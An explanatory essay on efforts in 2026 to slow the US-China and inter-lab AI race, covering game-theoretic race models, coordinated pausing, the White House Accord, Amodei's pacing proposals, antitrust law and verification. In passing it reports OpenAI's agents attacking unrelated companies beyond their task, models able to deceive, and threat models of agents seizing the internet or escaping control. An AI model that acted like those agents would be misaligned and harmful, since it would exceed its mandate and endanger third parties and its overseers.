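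Stafford and colleagues find similar results when the model has three states and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But states in the model cannot make a treaty or reward each other for past restraint, and nobody has measured enmity between real governments. The most useful lesson for American policy is that holding a narrow lead over a hostile rival could be more dangerous than being far ahead or level. Stafford and colleagues advise against simply concluding that outsiders should widen or close the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

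### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for leading laboratories to slow down together. Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. President Trump disagreed, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He called the companies' fears "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". His former AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that companies afraid of their own models could slow down without anybody's permission, and accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. Garekar reports that leaders in Congress wanted something done but had no firm plans.

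Trump claims that AI is not dangerous and that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. If the first claim is true, the United States has little reason to slow down, whatever China does.

People who take the danger of AI seriously can also fear a Chinese lead. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that such a lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China so that it could slow its own AI development without losing its lead.

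The size of America's lead affects how long an American slowdown could last. In December 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, the lead would last three months if American laboratories stopped and six if they went at half speed. It would last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, because they would then have less to copy. American laboratories may also be further ahead with models they have not released. Trump's argument is therefore strong against a slowdown of a year or more that binds only American companies, but much weaker against a six-week delay or audits that take place while research continues.

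Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger was a reason for the United States to race. He wrote that with a healthy lead, the country could give up some of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and could then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China not to attack while it is losing, and then either to accept American terms or to let the United States disarm it without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator inside the United States.

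They add that the plan works only if the leader wants to use its lead for safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. This seems to be the plan's biggest weakness. A government that treats every month of its lead as essential will find it hard to give any up, especially when the race is nearly won.

### What Chinese officials and commentators answered

Within two days, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. In the state-run Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the proposal an attempt by the leaders to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that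 audits and safety tests would slow smaller competitors more than the companies that could easily afford them.

The newspaper cited the companies' conduct as evidence for this. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, among other deals for computing power. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. On the American side, Sacks had made much the same accusation.

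These facts are a fair reason to doubt the companies' motives, but they are little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. A slowdown by American companies alone could hardly protect American dominance, because Chinese companies would benefit. The accusation that a slowdown is meant to protect that dominance is more convincing against a plan under which China slows down while the United States keeps restricting its access to chips, since that would keep China behind. A Chinese leader could believe everything Amodei writes about the danger and still refuse such a plan, or demand access to chips in return.

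### Is China racing for the same thing?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They see no public sign that China is trying to get there first, and none of the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the story of a race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely by people in the West, many of whom profit from it. He thinks the real race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies. The United States has not always acted as if it were racing China either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

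There is evidence on the other side too. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. *The Great AI Game*, by the Austrian research institute oiip, calls the contest between the two countries "genuinely first-past-the-post", unlike the one facing everyone else.

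Most of this shows that China wants to be strong in AI, not that it wants to build superintelligence first. Open-weight releases are also an odd choice for a country in a secret race, because American companies can download the models. According to Global Times, Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in a spring 2026 report. But public statements and product releases are weak evidence of what a government might be doing in secret.

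China also regulates AI more than the argument for American deregulation suggests. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. An order that Trump signed in June 2026, by contrast, let companies decide whether the government reviewed their new models. The Chinese rules are largely about what chatbots tell people, so they affect releases more than the pace of research. China has also shown some signs of concern about larger dangers. Castillo and Chan report that the head of its Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

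Trump's argument depends less on China's goals than both sides tend to assume. A laboratory that wants only cheap and useful products may still train very powerful models, and could take the lead if American companies stopped for long enough. China's goals matter more for what would happen next, because a country that wanted AI mainly for its factories would have less reason to rush through the most dangerous stage of development and more reason to accept a limit on it.

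### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. They asked researchers to help respond to these risks and explored descriptions of AI development that would encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that describing AI competition as an arms race misrepresented the real risks of AI and added new ones.

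The assurance game described at the start shows how this could happen. In that example, a developer holds back only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Suppose a government is 80% sure, and then a series of speeches about winning lowers its confidence to 70%. It now does better by racing, even though the technology and the prize haven't changed. Its rival sees this and becomes less confident too.

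The warning that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling is right only if the two countries are in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would race whatever their leaders said. The warning is also hard to test, because leaders talk about a race more when competition really has increased. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. A set of Cambridge essays covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* repeated the warning in 2026, but eight years of such warnings have not stopped governments from describing AI as a race.

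Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice". One example is a proposal in Congress in 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China. He thinks the belief depends on three assumptions:

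| Assumption | Abiri's answer |
|---|---|
| Extra speed brings a lasting lead | The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months |
| Removing rules makes innovation much faster | Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment |
| The lead is worth the loss of safety | Unsafe AI makes cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control more likely for everyone |

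His answer about lasting leads is a good argument against permanent deregulation, since a country would give up its safeguards for an advantage of a few months. But it also means that a country that slows down alone could lose its lead in a few months. His answer about innovation works for disclosure rules or audits, but not for a deliberate slowdown, which is meant to slow development. His answer about safety, that a country is not more secure if it wins with a system it cannot control, is the most important because it applies even if he is wrong about the other two.

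### Three ways to lose

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for the United States in a race to superintelligence, the simplest being that it might lose the race.

Competition between the United States and China could also lead to war. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and might tempt some states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. AI capability is harder to measure than missile stockpiles, which spy satellites can count, so two states could each enter a war expecting to win. A state that saw its rival's AI improving very rapidly might attack before the rival became too strong to defeat. The two countries might already fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

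Rendall and colleagues are not sure a state would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it might do so again if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

The remaining danger is that people lose control of the AI, which would ruin the winner as well as the loser. This danger most clearly separates the race from earlier ones. As in Grace's games, the greater the danger is, the less reason each country has to be first. Much of the disagreement between Trump and his critics is therefore about how hard AI is to control.

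The paper is less helpful on what the United States should do if it slows down and China doesn't. Its main advice is to avoid provoking China into a race and to work harder on safety. A government could do both without slowing down.

### What each side would need to verify

Before either country could safely slow down for long, it would need to know that the other was doing the same:

| What to check | Why it is hard |
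|---|---|
| How much computing power the other country has | Companies can smuggle chips or rent computers abroad |
| What the computers are doing | The same chips can train a new model or serve customers |
| How capable the unreleased models are | Tests are imprecise, and inspectors could learn valuable secrets |
| Whether the limit covers everyone | A government could exempt a military project |

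Smuggling and remote access already make chips hard to count. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to crack down on both smuggling and China's remote use of data centres in other countries. China, in turn, would need evidence that American laboratories had slowed down, that the next president would not lift the limit, and that the United States would not use chip controls to extend its lead in the meantime.

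Inspectors would also have to be quick, because a secret project gains ground until somebody finds it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies. If both countries agree to go at half speed, but the one three months behind secretly continues at full speed, it catches up after six months.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept so much monitoring. Better algorithms may also eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and counting chips would then not be enough. The experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also think traditional arms control is poorly suited to this technology. They suggest new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

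After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced something much smaller: a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its models. By the middle of November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (2026). Such a channel could keep either side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, but it does not give them a way to know how fast the other is developing AI.

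Countries can cooperate in some ways without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, sharing could backfire if a small improvement in control persuaded a cautious rival to use a system it had been afraid to use. This danger is smaller if the rival would have gone ahead anyway, as people who say that China will never slow down believe it would.

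## Attempts to slow every developer at once

A shared rule would let each developer slow down without falling behind a rival, but each would also gain by breaking the rule in secret. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, where racing gains a developer 3 points, developers will keep to a rule only if breaking it loses them more than 3 points on average. If inspectors notice only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 6 points. Some proposals reduce what a developer gains from speed, while others make breaches easier to notice or increase the penalty.

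### Pausing after a failed test

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a procedure based on tests for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume once their models meet agreed safety thresholds. A developer that finds a danger has less to fear from stopping, because its closest rivals stop too.

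The procedure comes in four versions. The last column of the table gives their risk under American competition law, as assessed by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

| Version | Who would notice a developer that carried on | What carrying on would cost | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Outsiders, if they hear about the failed test | Bad publicity | Low |
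| Developers agree to pause together | The other developers, if they can inspect one another | Whatever the agreement provides | High |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | The auditor | Whatever the contract provides | Lower, but still real |
| The law requires tests and pauses | A regulator | Legal penalties | Very low |

Public pressure alone has a poor record. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

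All four versions depend on the tests. A developer that expects a failed test to stop its work has a reason to test less thoroughly, unless somebody else runs the tests. The results may also be unclear. Anthropic often could not tell whether its own models had crossed a danger threshold, and its rivals would be even less willing to stop work over an ambiguous result from another developer's model.

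### Sharing the winner's profits

Under a windfall clause, a developer promises to give away part of its profits if AI ever makes them enormous, such as more than 1% of the world's yearly output. The clause doesn't limit how fast developers work, but it is meant to make losing the race less bad, so that they have less reason to neglect safety.

The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of how sharing the prize affects risk. If two teams don't know their own capability, and μ and enmity are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Now suppose the winner must give the loser a quarter of its prize. A safe win is then worth 0.75 to the winner and 0.25 to the loser. The difference, 0.5, is two thirds of what the winner keeps, so sharing has the same effect as lowering enmity from 1 to 2/3. Safety rises to 0.75, and the risk falls to 25%. If the winner gives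 up a third of the prize, both teams take complete precautions.

This works only if the loser receives the money or cares about whoever does. If the quarter goes to strangers whom neither team cares about, winning is worth less, but the winner also has less to lose in a disaster. The two changes cancel out, and the risk stays at 50%.

In Gan's model of three labs, giving the money to the public does help, because each lab also has an existing business that it would lose in a catastrophe. Gan's figures imply that cutting the prize by two thirds while leaving those businesses unchanged would lower the risk from 75% to 49%.

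Auditors could notice a breach fairly easily, since profits on that scale are hard to hide, and a court could order the company to pay. But the payment is due only after the race ends. If the winner controlled a superintelligence by then, it might be able to ignore the court. The clause also does little about hostility that isn't about money, such as a government's fear that a rival state will dominate it.

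### What people said and did in 2026

Several attempts to slow the whole industry took place between June and December 2026. The table separates proposals and promises from actions companies and governments had taken.

| Month | What people said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did too | No joint pause followed |
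| July | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow the frontier | OpenAI paused training, because of its own agents' attack |
| September | Amodei proposed three steps, and the heads of rival companies reacted favourably | Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators and later began working with them |
| September | Six companies promised controls and audits in the White House Accord | In December the White House announced deadlines for them |
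| November | Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI | Anthropic delayed training its next model and adopted a shorter version of the limit |

Anthropic made its offer in an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The company argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop the leading developers. According to Felstead, Anthropic wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

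This is how a developer would behave in an assurance game. Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer at the time, because nobody could yet do the checking.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the American government to "support an international effort" to develop the missing technical and governance tools. Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The statement set no limit that a lab could breach, but it may have been useful because rivals learned about one another's views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In an assurance game, a lab is more likely to hold back if it knows that its rivals' leaders also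 worry about the danger. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

Fortune (2026) called the statement's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested it might have been chosen with the political situation in mind. The government was already holding back individual models. It had suspended two of Anthropic's, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Each decision slowed only one company's sales, and there were few published rules, so no developer could rely on its rivals facing the same limit.

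After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman also said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new capabilities, Axios reported.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked companies unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

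He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. The models of 2026 could deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

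He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
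3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Embedded evaluators make it harder for a lab to break a promise secretly, though they do not reduce what it gains from speed. Throwing them out would also warn everyone else. Secrecy matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where moderately dangerous races become harder to stop the longer companies can hide their progress. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have a regulator behind them, whereas a lab that breaks a voluntary commitment risks mainly its reputation.

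An agreed limit on development speed would directly change labs' incentives, because a lab that slowed down would no longer fall behind others that obeyed the limit. Amodei's summary of this step doesn't specify the limit or the penalty for exceeding it.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who would have to help carry out the idea, all responded favourably, and some state legislators called for a mutually agreed framework. None of these responses was binding. OpenAI, for example, had begun training a significantly more powerful model two weeks before Amodei's essay, and Altman's support did not commit the company to stop.

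### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Gan describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

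- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies left open the possibility that lawmakers would later make the steps compulsory. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). At the same event, he supported rapid construction of data centres.

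Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The Accord has produced some deadlines that can be checked, but by early December it was too soon to know what the auditors would find.

An auditor may notice that a company has neglected its own controls, but the public may not find out, because the Accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. A company that neglected its controls would lose some trust at the White House and might make a stricter law more likely.

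Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. Safety audits do not change what a lab gains by finishing early or how little of the danger it takes into account, so the three labs in the model still put half their computing power into capability research. Even if the four layers became law, each lab would still be free to choose its speed.

Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety work, though far less than a common rule would. If every lab raised the share of computing power it spent on safety from 5% to 10%, the risk would fall from 75% to 67.5%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would speed up, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

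Gan did not model how audits work in practice, so this finding is about what labs would want to do. A lab that had to wait for an auditor's approval before a training run would slow down whether or not it wanted to. But none of the four layers, as Gan describes them, lets an auditor stop a run.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of the frontier as a whole. It would also cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposed using such a law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and that he wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had obeyed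 it.

Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could make the wait much longer. The lab could still do research with its older models during the wait.

A waiting period reduces one advantage of being ahead, which is that a lab can immediately use a stronger model to build the next one and so turn a small lead into a larger one. The wait gives rivals two or three months to catch up before the leading lab can start.

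Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much this would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much it would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
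|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The total delay can be longer than one waiting period because each new model has its own wait. But it is much shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's estimates are also very uncertain, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But the proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could try to avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps.

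Gould and Bostock point out that four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for a law. This was in addition to its experimental 14-day waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

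Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while the training run waits, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, since one company can lose much of its lead through a delay that does little to postpone the danger. This is the main argument for a rule that applies to every developer.

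The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver needed to stop. He had thought Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to 50, but after the second essay he revised the figure to 85.

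Lifland is more favourable to the experiment. He thinks it would gain a useful amount of time if Anthropic kept it up, and that practising the technique is valuable in itself. But he thinks many years of slower progress are necessary, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. They disagree about how long to wait largely because they disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe.

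Outsiders would struggle to catch a lab that broke a 14-day rule. Evaluators embedded in the lab could check which models its researchers were using, and Anthropic already has such evaluators. If it broke this promise, it would lose credibility but pay no fine.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies that turned such promises into a joint agreement might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

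Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lower the quality of its members' work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a lab's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years in court and triple damages.

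The agreements most likely to work also carry the greatest legal risk, because commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving would all help prove in court that an agreement existed. Labs face less risk if each decides for itself, but this also gives them the least assurance about one another.

Gan argues that a limit on research differs from an ordinary cartel because labs that put less computing power into research would have more for customers, and so would supply more at any given level of capability. However, customers would wait longer for better models, and because Gan's model has no prices, it cannot show whether they would be better off overall. Even the Accord may raise competition concerns, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, though those standards cover safety, not speed.

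Lawmakers could remove much of the antitrust problem. Felstead's earlier article in Lawfare suggested protecting safety cooperation the way American law already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also publish guidance, and by June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The cleanest solution would be a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, because developers would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Felstead considered this the least likely to happen soon.

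*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also discusses joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. These could reduce the danger without an agreement to stop, but none of them limits how fast a lab develops AI.

### What an inspector would measure

Enforcing a limit on the pace of AI development requires deciding what to measure. Capability matters most, but tests of it are imprecise, and a lab can dispute the result. Lifland expects arguments over whether to block a particular model to be unavoidable in the current state of the science. He still wants the government to have the power to block one, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own risks. He would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research than block models that reach certain capability levels without better safeguards.

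Computing power is easier to count, but a lab can use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research or train a stronger model. Suppose a rule limits capability research to 10% of a lab's computing power, and the lab uses another 2% for capability research but labels it safety work. In Gan's model, where progress rises with the square root of computing power, the lab would progress about 10% faster than if it had followed the rule. Researchers also keep finding methods that get more from the same chips, so the limit would have to tighten over time to hold progress at a constant speed.

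A waiting period is easier to check because it depends on dates and on which model the researchers use. But someone still has to decide when training ended and whether the new model is capable enough for the waiting period to apply.

Secret research is especially tempting when everybody else obeys. If three evenly matched labs follow Gan's common rule and one of them secretly gains a three-month head start, its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to 39%. That raises its expected payoff by about 8%, before counting the extra danger. To deter it, a penalty would have to exceed 8% of everything the lab expected to own, or 16% if inspectors caught only half of such breaches. For a company worth a trillion dollars, 8% is $80 billion. None of the voluntary promises of 2026 carries a penalty close to that.

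Employee-like access would help inspectors but would not guarantee that they succeed. OpenAI's own staff failed to act on early signs of their agents' misconduct before the Hugging Face attack. Outside evaluators could make the same mistake, and a lab hiding a project would not help them.

### Developers who have not agreed

Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies that signed the Accord, although Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, in December. A statute could cover every developer in the United States, but not the Chinese developers, who were about three months behind at the end of 2026. The Trump administration objects to slowing down for that reason.

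A limit on American labs could still last for a while if Chinese labs advanced more slowly. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips to slow them, and Mowshowitz supports three bills before Congress with the same aim. Lifland doubts that this can provide enough time, because he expects the necessary slowdown to last far longer than America's lead. If negotiations with China failed, he would want American labs to resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

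A new company could also enter after the others had slowed. The later it started, the more it could copy from published work, and it would have no lead to protect. A rule for anyone using more than a certain amount of computing power would cover such a company without burdening small developers, but it would have to change as training became cheaper.

### Do the leaders want to protect their lead?

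Dave Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom on safety, but he objects to letting Amodei set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. The company was coming off two profitable quarters, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. David Sacks and Chinese commentators made similar accusations.

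A leading lab has something to gain if every lab slows down equally. It stays ahead for longer, saves money on research, and has more time to sell its existing models before they become obsolete. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Investors did not seem alarmed. On the day of the second essay, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh. The rise is weak evidence about the company's motives, because the price had been volatile since the shares began trading and investors may have been reacting to something else.

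Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. The delay to its next model supports him, since it binds only Anthropic. So does his wish to keep companies liable for accidents and to let states pass stricter laws, both of which could cost a leading company a lot of money.

A commercial reason to support a slowdown also doesn't show that a lab is wrong about the danger. Even purely selfish competitors in a prisoner's dilemma would want a limit that binds them all.

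Self-interest matters more for the details of a rule, such as which developers it covers and who measures their progress. Requiring expensive audits without limiting the speed of development would tend to favour large companies that can pay for them. A cap on the computing power that each of the largest labs may use for research would hold back the leaders and let smaller rivals catch up. If Anthropic and OpenAI supported such a cap, with outsiders doing the measuring, their support would be much harder to explain as an attempt to protect their lead.
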